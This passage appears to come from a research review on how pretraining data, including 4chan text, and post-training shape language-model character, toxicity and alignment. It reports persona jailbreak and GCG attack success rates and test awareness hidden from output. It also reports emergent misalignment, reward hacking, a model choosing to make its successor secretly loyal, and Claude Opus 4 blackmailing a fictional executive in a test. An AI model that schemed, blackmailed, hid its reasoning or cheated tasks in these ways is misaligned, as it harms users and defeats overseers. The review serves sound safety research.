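Here v is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. Suppose τ is 3. An activation with a projection of 5 doesn't change, because the smaller of 5 − 3 = 2 and 0 is 0. For an activation with a projection of 1, the smaller of 1 − 3 = −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 3. The researchers set the minimum near the default assistant's typical position and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

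They tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks that cast the model as someone likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65–89% of the time across the three models, so Deshpande and colleagues' basic method still worked on much newer models. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, which means roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks would still work. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. They chose the best of many settings using the same tests, so the result may slightly overstate the benefit.

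Capped models could still play characters. The capped Qwen took on the broker's role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. In another conversation, a simulated user in distress hinted at suicide. The uncapped Llama endorsed the idea, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The users were simulated and the models weren't the most capable available, but the results suggest that a developer can limit a character's behaviour without removing the character from the corpus.

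### Use in practice by late 2026

Developers now use models' activations for auditing and monitoring, but there is less evidence that they use them to control a deployed assistant's persona. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who also worked on persona vectors and the assistant axis, describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. This work has become more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

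*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One model writes a description of an activation, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention one. The written descriptions could reveal unexpected traits, which a persona vector can't do because someone has to describe the trait it detects in advance.

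The December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* discusses how Anthropic used simple activation steering to study Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

Inoculation prompting seems closest to routine use for controlling character. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 result by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used it in production reinforcement learning and got a 75–90% reduction in the emergent misalignment caused by cheating on tasks. Activation capping was further from routine use in January 2026, when Lu and colleagues described putting it into production as an open challenge. It's unclear whether any company has done so since.

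### Where a steerable trait came from

If adding a vector makes a model sarcastic, the model can represent something that produces sarcasm. The result would be the same whether the model had learned sarcasm from 4chan, fan fiction or newspaper columns.

Earlier checkpoints can at least show when a trait became available. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports that vectors from OLMo-3 7B's early pretraining could still steer the finished assistant towards traits such as evil and impoliteness, so pretraining must have supplied those directions. In post-training, training on example answers reduced the effect of only the impoliteness vector. The evil vector's effect weakened later, when the developers trained the model on preferences between answers. The two vectors changed in parallel during pretraining, so their representations may be linked. That would help to explain why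 megasilverfist's harmless swearing brought out some hostility.

Even so, a vector that steers a model successfully is not necessarily the exact direction the model normally uses. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones but still worked. If quite different directions can bring out the same trait, matching a vector to particular web pages is weak evidence that those pages taught the model that trait.

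OLMo-3 was trained on Dolma 3, which probably contains hardly any imageboard text, but the model still formed directions for evil and impoliteness. Removing 4chan from a corpus would therefore probably not remove these traits, although adding more 4chan text might change how strongly a model represents them or how easily steering can suppress them. Researchers had already tested these effects in 2025 by steering smaller models that they had pretrained on different amounts of 4chan text.

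## Adding 4chan to pretraining: the OLMo-1B experiment

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained twelve small models on mixtures of clean web text and 4chan posts, then steered them away from toxic output. The models with some 4chan in their data wrote more toxic text by default than the models without any, but less after steering. This is the most direct evidence so far for keeping forum text in a corpus, although the experiment measured toxicity and not character.

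### Why a rare concept may be harder to steer

Earlier studies had found that alignment training tends to bypass a model's mechanism for producing toxic text instead of removing it. Li and colleagues reasoned that if the mechanism stays, a clearer internal representation of toxicity might at least make the mechanism easier to control.

Their argument starts from a problem with editing activations. A network usually represents many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so it can't give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others. Researchers call the resulting overlap superposition. For instance, if the directions for toxicity and medical language overlap, steering a model away from toxicity will also disturb what it writes about medicine.

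Li and colleagues measure this overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. For feature i, with a direction vᵢ of length 1, it is the largest absolute cosine between that direction and any other feature's direction:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Entanglement ranges from 0, when a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others and steering along it doesn't affect them, to 1, when it lies on the same line as another feature's direction. The formula uses the absolute value because features with opposite directions are just as hard to separate, as weakening one strengthens the other.

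Three features in two dimensions each have an entanglement of cos 60° = 0.5 if their lines are 60 degrees apart. If two of the lines are instead 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the close pair each have an entanglement of 0.94 and the third has 0.17. So making one feature easier to steer can make others harder to steer.

With N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). For three features in two dimensions, this bound is 0.5, so the even arrangement is the best possible.

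The researchers first tested the idea on a toy model whose main activations had only four dimensions. It learned sequences from three artificial sources, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in its own way and supplied four distinct sequences. That makes 12 features, and the lower bound is:

√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

They then made one source rarer than the other two, varied how rare it was, and trained the model ten times on each mixture. Features from the common sources had an average entanglement of about 0.8, well above the bound. The rare source's features were more entangled, but their entanglement fell sharply towards that average as more of the data came from that source.

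By analogy, toxicity might be a rare and badly entangled feature in a model trained on filtered text, and adding toxic text might help separate it from other features. The toy result supports only part of this, since more data made the rare features about as easy to separate as the common ones, but not easier. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) gives some support from real language models. It found that models represent factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital, more linearly when the two terms appear together more often in the pretraining data. This finding may not extend to toxicity, which is a much vaguer concept.

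### Clean text with added 4chan

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues used the design of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They took clean text from C4, a filtered collection of Common Crawl web pages, and 4chan text from the /pol/ dataset that Kilcher used for GPT-4chan. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share of the corpus from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

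Because the amount of C4 was constant, no model could have got worse from having less clean text. But the models with more 4chan also trained on more text overall. To check whether this affected general knowledge, the researchers compared models after the same number of tokens. On MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%, accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan, 32.8% with 20% 4chan, and 31.4% with 25%. Average accuracy on eight other tests stayed between 51% and 52%. So 4chan did little damage to general ability, but these results only weakly support the hobbyist claim that it makes models more intelligent.

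Only 37% of the posts in the 4chan dataset have a toxicity score above 0.5, so Li and colleagues exaggerate when they describe the data as almost completely toxic. If toxic posts are about as long as the others, less than 4% of a corpus that is 10% 4chan data is toxic text from 4chan.

### Reading toxicity from the activations

The researchers next tested how easily a linear probe could detect toxicity in the models' activations. They used ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written toxic and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups. They describe OLMo-1B as having 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are components that gather information from earlier tokens. For each of the 384 heads, they trained a probe on four fifths of 8,960 statements and tested it on the rest.

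Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the model with none (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7 to 1.2). The gain is small, but the model with 4chan data also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, and those heads matter most for the steering method the researchers used. All the heads in a model come from the same training run, so the narrow confidence interval doesn't measure how much the result would vary between runs.

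In another test, they trained probes on a different set of labelled comments and looked up the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the best probe's direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the one trained with 4chan data. Many of the tokens on both lists are fragments of words, so this adds only a little evidence.

The paper's abstract describes OLMo-1B's representation of toxicity as less entangled, but the researchers measured entanglement only in the toy model. Probe accuracy doesn't measure entanglement, because a concept can be easy to read from a model's activations even when its direction overlaps with those of other concepts. Steering along that direction would then cause side effects.

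### Inference-time intervention

Two years earlier, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had introduced a form of activation steering to make models more truthful. They had noticed that a probe could distinguish true answers from false ones in LLaMA 7B's activations much more accurately than the model answered the same questions. The gap was about 40 percentage points, so the model seemed to have information that it wasn't using. Their method works as follows:

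1. Train a probe on each attention head, and rank the heads by the probes' accuracy.
2. Choose the best heads. For each one, find a direction θ that leads from false answers to true ones, and the standard deviation σ of the head's activations along it.
3. While the model writes, shift the output of each chosen head along its direction at every token.

The shift is:

h′ = h + ασθ

Here α sets the strength. The persona vectors in the previous section change the activations of a whole layer, whereas this method changes only the heads where the concept is easiest to detect, which should disturb the rest of the model less. The method raised the TruthfulQA truthfulness score of Alpaca, an early open assistant, from 32.5% to 65.1%. If α is too large, the model becomes less helpful.

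To reduce toxicity, Li and colleagues steered 30 of OLMo-1B's 384 attention heads at strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong). Steering shifts a head's activations by the strength times σ, their standard deviation along the toxicity direction, so the same strength can produce a larger shift in one model than in another. For example, if σ were 0.5 for a head in the clean model and 1 in the model trained with 4chan data, weak steering would shift its activations by 2 units in the first model and 4 in the second.

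### More toxic by default, less toxic after steering

The researchers had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and another 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, the collection by Gehman and colleagues. Google's Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity, here on a scale from 0 to 100. To measure damage to the models' general language ability, the researchers calculated their loss on ordinary web text. These are the ToxiGen results for the clean model and the model with 10% 4chan, where lower is better in every column:

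| | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without intervention, adding 4chan data made the model more toxic. But weak steering lowered its toxicity score by 33 points, compared with 5 points for the clean model. With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the clean model was with even the strongest steering.

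Toxicity after steering fell as 4chan's share of the corpus grew to about 10%, then rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues call 10% a sweet spot for models and datasets of this size, and advise developers to find their own best share by experiment. The toy model doesn't explain the rise, since entanglement there levelled off as the rare source supplied more data. Perhaps a larger share of 4chan makes 4chan-style text so probable that the same steering can't suppress it.

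### What the steering cost

Weak steering raised the loss of the model with 4chan only slightly, from 2.62 to 2.65, which means that the model assigned the correct next token about 3% less probability on average. Strong steering raised the loss to 3.23, which cuts that probability by almost half. Some of the very low toxicity in the bottom row may therefore come from text too incoherent to be offensive.

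Medium steering raised the loss by 0.23 in the model with 4chan and by 0.12 in the clean model, and strong steering also did about twice as much damage in the model with 4chan. This is some evidence against the idea that 4chan made toxicity less entangled with everything else, since we might then expect steering at a given strength to do less damage. The evidence isn't decisive, because the same value of α may have pushed the model with 4chan further.

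It is fairer to compare the models' losses at similar levels of toxicity. On ToxiGen, the model trained with 4chan data does much better by this measure. With weak steering, it had a toxicity score of 16.3 and a loss of 2.65, while the clean model needed strong steering to reach a score of 19.8, with a loss of 2.88.

On RealToxicityPrompts, its advantage is much smaller:

| | Toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|
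| Clean, medium steering | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Adding 4chan lowers the loss by 0.07 in the upper pair, but the two models in the lower pair are almost equal. The benefit may be larger on ToxiGen because of the probes. If the researchers used their ToxiGen probes to choose which heads to steer, the steering would probably suit ToxiGen better than RealToxicityPrompts. RealToxicityPrompts is arguably more useful to a developer because its prompts come from real web text. The main result goes in the same direction on both tests, but the ToxiGen table alone makes the case for 4chan look stronger than it is.

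### Fine-tuning and preference training

Li and colleagues also tested two common forms of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers, while direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses pairs of answers and trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. These are the toxicity scores on ToxiGen:

| 4chan in the corpus | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
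|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

Adding 4chan data lowered toxicity by 11 points with DPO, but by less than two points with supervised fine-tuning. The smaller drop could easily be noise, since there were only two pretraining runs per mixture. DPO also did better on RealToxicityPrompts, where toxicity fell from 29.7 without 4chan data to 13.0 with 10%. The loss hardly changed, while medium and strong steering raised it much more.

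The contrast may arise because preference pairs, unlike example answers, show a model what to avoid as well as what to write. A model that represents toxicity clearly could use that representation to tell a rejected answer from a preferred one. This is speculative, especially since the preference data, UltraFeedback, mostly rewards helpfulness. If it is right, a developer who relies only on example answers would gain almost nothing from adding 4chan.

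The DPO result is the most relevant to real assistants, because DPO changes the model's parameters and needs no steering while the model runs. It also suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on one way of editing activations. Anyone with access to the parameters could still fine-tune the model again, and the base model trained with 4chan data is more toxic than one trained on clean text. A company that publishes its base models would have to weigh these risks against the benefit to its assistants.

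Li and colleagues also tested resistance to GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. On 200 prompts, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the one with 10% 4chan data. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. That 7.5-point difference is only 15 prompts and could be due to chance, and strong steering had also damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one.

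### Labelling toxic text during pretraining

Developers can also keep toxic text and tell the model which text is toxic. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues proposed two ways to do this. They split a corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with the Perspective API. Their first method, MEDA, adds a score to the start of some samples, such as "toxicity: 0.5" for toxic ones and "toxicity: 0.1" for clearly harmless ones. The second, INST, adds a sentence instead, such as "This is a non-toxic post."

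They left some samples unlabelled so that the models would also learn to handle ordinary text. INST labelled 90% of the samples that scored at least 0.5 and 90% of those below 0.1, but none in between. To generate text with the finished model, the developer puts the harmless label before the prompt.

Prabhumoye and colleagues trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. With the label in the prompt, INST reduced the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 samples by 61% on average, compared with models trained on unlabelled text. Replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones reduced that chance by only 17%. INST also slightly improved the models' ability to recognise offensive text.

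Labels should help because the model's predictions are a weighted sum over kinds of writer. During pretraining, each label reliably indicates what sort of text follows, so the model learns to predict different text after each one. The harmless label then lowers the weight on toxic writers. Without labels, the model has to infer the kind of writer from the prompt, which may be ambiguous.

4chan's style might act as a label for toxic text. On RealToxicityPrompts, a prompt asking for respectful text barely changed the clean model's toxicity score, from 31.2 to 31.0, but it lowered the score of the model with 10% 4chan from 46.1 to 24.8. C4's remaining toxic passages are probably scattered among ordinary pages, so a polite request does little to predict whether one will follow. In the mixed corpus, much of the toxic text comes from a single board with an easily recognized style, where posts would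 rarely begin by asking for inclusive language. If this is the main reason for the improvement, the same amount of toxic text spread over ordinary web pages might help much less.

In Li and colleagues' comparison, MEDA and INST, which both label pretraining text by toxicity, scored 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, with losses of 2.71 and 2.73. With weak steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan data did better on both measures. On RealToxicityPrompts, the labels hardly helped. But a model can learn about toxicity from labels only if the corpus contains enough toxic text. In Prabhumoye and colleagues' corpus, about 4% of samples scored at least 0.5 for toxicity. C4 has much less, so if Li and colleagues labelled C4 alone, the comparison put labelling at a disadvantage. A developer could also combine the methods by adding 4chan posts and labelling them.

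That 4% is also close to the share of toxic posts that 4chan would contribute if it made up 10% of the training mixture. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one describes long samples and the other short posts. Still, the best mixture in the OLMo-1B experiment may have been about as toxic as an ordinary unfiltered corpus. The result would then support avoiding heavy filtering more than it supports adding 4chan to a corpus that already contains toxic text.

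### Whether the answer is definitive

Li and colleagues list among their contributions a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data out of pretraining. The paper's conclusion is more careful, and rightly treats the choice of data as an empirical question.

One problem is that all twelve models were small, with about a billion parameters and fewer than 26 billion training tokens. The 10% mixture included roughly two billion tokens of 4chan. A corpus of four trillion tokens would contain as much similar text if such text made up only 0.05% of the total, so a model trained on it might learn a clear representation of toxicity without any additional 4chan. But the share could matter more than the absolute amount, as the toy model suggests, and only larger experiments can settle which matters more.

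The toxicity score is another problem, since trolls who avoid rude words can score low, as those in the thread about rinsing rice probably would. The experiment also didn't test whether the models were sincere, gave good advice or kept a consistent character, so we can't conclude that steering removed the 4chan persona, or even that the unsteered models had a stable one. It would help to have people read the continuations, or to score them separately for mockery and deception.

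The most important gap is the lack of a control for the kind of text. Besides being more toxic than C4, 4chan consists of short replies and arguments, with slang, jokes and misunderstandings, any of which could help a model recognise hostile language. The ToxiGen probes reduce this problem somewhat because they separate toxic statements from harmless ones with a similar origin, so the direction they find probably isn't just a contrast between forums and articles. But they can't show which part of the 4chan data made that direction clearer.

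One good control would replace the 4chan posts with the same amount of text from a friendly forum, and another would use toxic text that isn't conversational, such as hateful essays. If the friendly forum gave most of the benefit, developers could keep conversational text and filter out the abuse, but if only 4chan worked, the case for keeping toxic text would be much stronger. Each model took less than 12 hours to train on 16 processors, so a well-funded laboratory could easily run both controls.

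### Replies and related experiments

No published study seems to have repeated the experiment with those controls or with much larger models. The closest studies examine when removing bad data works. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models stayed ignorant of the subject through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on it, so filtering worked far better than the toxicity experiments would suggest.

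They speculate that the difference is between knowledge and propensities. In their account, precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a developer can remove it by filtering out those documents. A propensity, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge, so a model can develop it from many kinds of text. If they are right, filtering out imageboards might leave a model with the propensity to troll but without the knowledge to recognise triple brackets around a name as an antisemitic code.

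Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering can even make a model easier to control. They removed individual medical tokens from the pretraining data of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, then trained it to refuse medical questions. The model refused new medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and hardly ever refused ordinary ones. A model trained on data with whole documents removed instead refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

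Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict the findings on toxicity. Their model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words in a hostile way, so a model can't recognise it by unfamiliarity alone. Their filtered models were also worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology text from infectious disease text. A model trained without forum text might similarly learn to avoid anything that looks like a forum post, without being able to tell a troll from someone making a friendly joke.

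Prior exposure can also do harm. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial world to vary the share of pretraining data that showed a misaligned version of each task, from 32.5% to 100%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on narrow misaligned examples. More exposure in pretraining tended to make the bad behaviour spread further for a hard task, but made little difference for an easy one. The setting is very far from web text, and even the lowest share is much higher than any in the OLMo-1B experiment. But the result suggests that a clearer representation of bad behaviour could make harmful fine-tuning more effective, as well as helping developers suppress the behaviour.

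The best-controlled study concerns refusals. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six models by continuing the pretraining of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B, each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One kind was harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. The other five were two sorts of general web text, mathematics, educational text and discussion of how AI should behave. All six models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

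After supervised fine-tuning, the models refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered the refusal rate, although it wasn't designed to. The rate fell by 32 percentage points in the model that had last trained on ordinary web text, but by only 24 in the one that had last trained on the harmful scenarios. Most other kinds of text gave little or no consistent protection, so the content mattered, not just the additional training.

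This experiment is limited evidence about 4chan because, unlike 4chan posts, the harmful scenarios came with critiques that explained what was wrong. It can't show whether the bad examples would have helped without those critiques. The protection also largely disappeared when other web text came after the scenarios, and it shrank from about 9 points to 0.5 when the same 500 million tokens followed four trillion tokens of earlier pretraining instead of 49 billion. The model trained on the scenarios refused more harmless requests, and the models' answers showed at most a weak difference in harmfulness when a separate classifier scored them.

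The same DPO dataset, UltraFeedback, lowered toxicity in Li and colleagues' models pretrained with 4chan data but weakened refusals in all of Lu and colleagues' main comparisons. A lower toxicity score after post-training therefore doesn't rule out that a model has become more willing to help with something dangerous.

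## Does character learned in pretraining survive post-training?

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining text affects how an assistant chooses to act, which a toxicity score can't show. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they pretrained models from scratch on different text, gave them all the same post-training, and then measured their choices. The pretraining texts differed in their writing about AI systems, not in forum abuse, so only some of the results carry over to imageboards.

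### Four models and 4,174 choices

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters. It trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion more in midtraining, a shorter final stage of pretraining with better text. The four differed in what they read about AI:

- **Unfiltered** trained on the web text as it was.
- **Filtered** trained on the same corpus after a blocklist had removed most writing about AI, including any document that named HAL 9000 or that mentioned both a robot and killing. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and other pages from the corpus filled the gap.
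- **Misalignment Upsampled** trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AIs that choose harmful actions. These made up about 1% of its tokens.
- **Alignment Upsampled** trained on the unfiltered text plus a similar amount about AIs that consider a harmful action and decide against it.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles about AI safety and from a textbook. For every article question, other models wrote about 2,800 synthetic documents for each of the two actions, in forms such as news stories, lectures and science fiction. They wrote none for the textbook questions.

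The misalignment rate here is the share of questions on which a model picks the harmful action, not a judge's verdict on free-form answers. In this table, researchers told every model that it was an AI:

| | Base model, articles | Base model, textbook | Assistant, articles | Assistant, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misalignment Upsampled | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
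| Alignment Upsampled | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

The documents about good AIs had a large effect that survived post-training, and adding them worked much better than filtering out writing about AI. But adding them also lowered average accuracy on seven ability tests from 49% to 45%. On one test of physical common sense, accuracy fell from 66% to 55%, where guessing would score 50%. Adding the documents only in midtraining or just after it lowered the average by two points. The Misalignment Upsampled model's average fell by three points, so the loss probably has little to do with the message of the documents.

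The third row shows an odd result: the model trained on documents about harmful AIs became a better assistant than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues proposed for 4chan data. But when they added such documents only in midtraining or just after it, the finished assistants chose the harmful action about 47% of the time, more often than the unfiltered model.

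This row looks even less reliable in light of the first version of *Alignment Pretraining*, posted on LessWrong in December 2025 and based on much less synthetic text. In that version, the Misalignment Upsampled assistant was worse than the unfiltered one, at 60% against 46% without a system prompt, and further training on harmless tasks returned some models to their base rates. In the revised version, further training on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code left the rates roughly where they were after post-training. Each model costs about $35,000 to train, and the researchers could afford only one run per condition, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

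### Doubts about the test

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% isn't good evidence that it had learned to be harmful. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias of this kind, and some of its gap from the filtered model may therefore reflect a poor grasp of the format. The 9% for Alignment Upsampled is much too low to explain this way.

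A commenter on the LessWrong post suspected that much of the effect came from how closely the synthetic documents resembled the test questions. The textbook questions only partly address this. Nobody wrote documents for them, but the same model wrote them in the same format about similar risks. Tice and colleagues also tried 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include kind AI characters, which worked far less well. They point out that most of a novel is plot and scenery.

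Fiction may do more in larger models. Anthropic reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution (its statement of the character it wants Claude to have) and stories about admirable AIs improved alignment on tests that looked nothing like the stories. *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company also traced Claude Opus 4's attempt to blackmail a fictional executive in a test to science fiction in its training data.

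The safety examples in Tice and colleagues' post-training were also mainly about misuse and toxicity, not AIs seeking power, so the post-training barely changed the unfiltered model. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 7B, a model of similar size, scored 14% on the article questions, almost as low as Alignment Upsampled. It had trained on far more text and had fuller post-training, so we can't tell which of these helped, but its score shows that a developer can get a similar default without the documents upsampled for that model. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, an earlier essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that pretraining is "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and that post-training will matter more as companies spend more on it.

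### Harmful fine-tuning undid the advantage

Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four assistants on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, using a separate copy for each subject. Such data is known to cause emergent misalignment. They asked the models the eight standard questions, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

All four models became broadly misaligned on all three datasets. The rates varied, but no pretraining condition did consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, Alignment Upsampled recommended "absolute censorship" to unify the world. After fine-tuning on the medical advice, the filtered model called for men to make most decisions in all areas of life. Every fine-tuned model also picked the harmful action much more often than before fine-tuning on the researchers' own two-choice test.

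A model has a default character, which it shows when nothing in the conversation calls for another, and reachable characters, which a prompt, a steering vector or a modest amount of fine-tuning can bring out. The documents about good AIs changed the default a great deal, but the bad adviser remained reachable.

The persona selection model predicts this. If each fine-tuning example fits a bad character L times better than a good one, then after n examples:

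odds(bad | n examples) = odds(bad) × Lⁿ

If we crudely treat the rates in the table as probabilities of a bad character, the unfiltered assistant starts with odds of 41 to 59 and Alignment Upsampled with 12 to 88, so the good documents cut the odds by a factor of about five. Even if each fine-tuning example is only 1% more likely to come from the bad character than from a good one, about 160 examples would undo that reduction (1.01¹⁶⁰ is about 5), and the fine-tuning datasets contain thousands. To prevent fine-tuning from bringing out a character, a developer would have to make its starting odds almost zero, and text about good AIs doesn't lower them that far.

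Filtering didn't work either. The filtered model's training data contained very little about evil machines but plenty about evil people, and the answer about men's authority doesn't depend on any knowledge of AI.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) gives a reason why fine-tuning brings out such characters so readily. A model can learn to give bad advice on one subject and still behave well elsewhere, but only if training includes an extra penalty. Learning to behave badly in general achieves a lower loss and is more stable, and the direction for it also has more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text.

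Misaligned models also seem to retain a good character that further training can bring back. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reports that fine-tuning misaligned models on good answers to almost any kind of task brought misalignment close to zero, whatever task had caused it.

### How far this applies to forum text

The change in default probably carries over only weakly. The synthetic documents describe what an AI does, and the test then tells the model that it is an AI. A 4chan thread describes anonymous people, and nothing in it suggests that the assistant is one of them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives some evidence that this link to the assistant matters. It inserted short comments into web documents during pretraining, in the voice of a persona with good values. First-person comments made the finished assistant follow those values better, while third-person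 comments hardly helped.

Tice and colleagues' personality tests measure something closer to trolling than a question about successor models does. The documents about good AIs lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences between models. If forum text makes a base model nastier in general, ordinary post-training may hide much of that too.

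Forum posts about chatbots are an exception. A thread celebrating Tay or "MechaHitler" describes an AI that trolls, so it could affect the assistant's default in the same way as the synthetic documents. A developer worried about defaults would have more reason to remove those threads than to remove the one about rinsing rice.

The failure to prevent emergent misalignment applies better to imageboards. Removing them would leave many other sources of bad characters in the training data, so it would probably have even less effect on which characters harmful fine-tuning can bring out.

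### Larger models and other documents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested some of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens about good AIs, another on as many about bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On most tests of ordinary chat, the good and bad documents had about the same effect, and both copies did at least as well as the third. On agentic tasks, the averages didn't differ significantly. Geodesic Research, the group behind the original study, now says that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" under the post-training that companies use.

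OpenAI added the documents late, which may have weakened their effect. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky action in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than one trained on them only at the end. In a smaller model with less training, the gap was 4 points. Leaving out the harmful documents, 5.5% of the tokens, didn't produce this improvement. The advantage in values from training on the comments early survived further training on chemistry text. But that further training raised compliance with plainly harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection against this.

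In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show that a small share of fine-tuning examples can change a model's default behaviour. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the highest profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of those decisions with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13%.

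The formula above explains the contrast. A decision that would follow from either motive fits both characters equally well, so L is 1 and the default stays as pretraining left it. The other 164 decisions fit one character better than the other, and they were enough to shift the default. In conversation, the profit-seeking model still described the charter accurately and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only interviewed it would have missed the change.

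In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar split between what Llama 3.3 70B said and what it did. They trained it on 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking (cheating to pass a task's tests) as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to approve of cheating, even when challenged. But when reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable prevented the misalignment. Other documents linked cheating to particular ethical views, so the method could create new associations even though it had failed to break the existing one between cheating and misalignment. If the association between swearing and hostility is equally firm, adding documents about friendly people who swear may not remove it.

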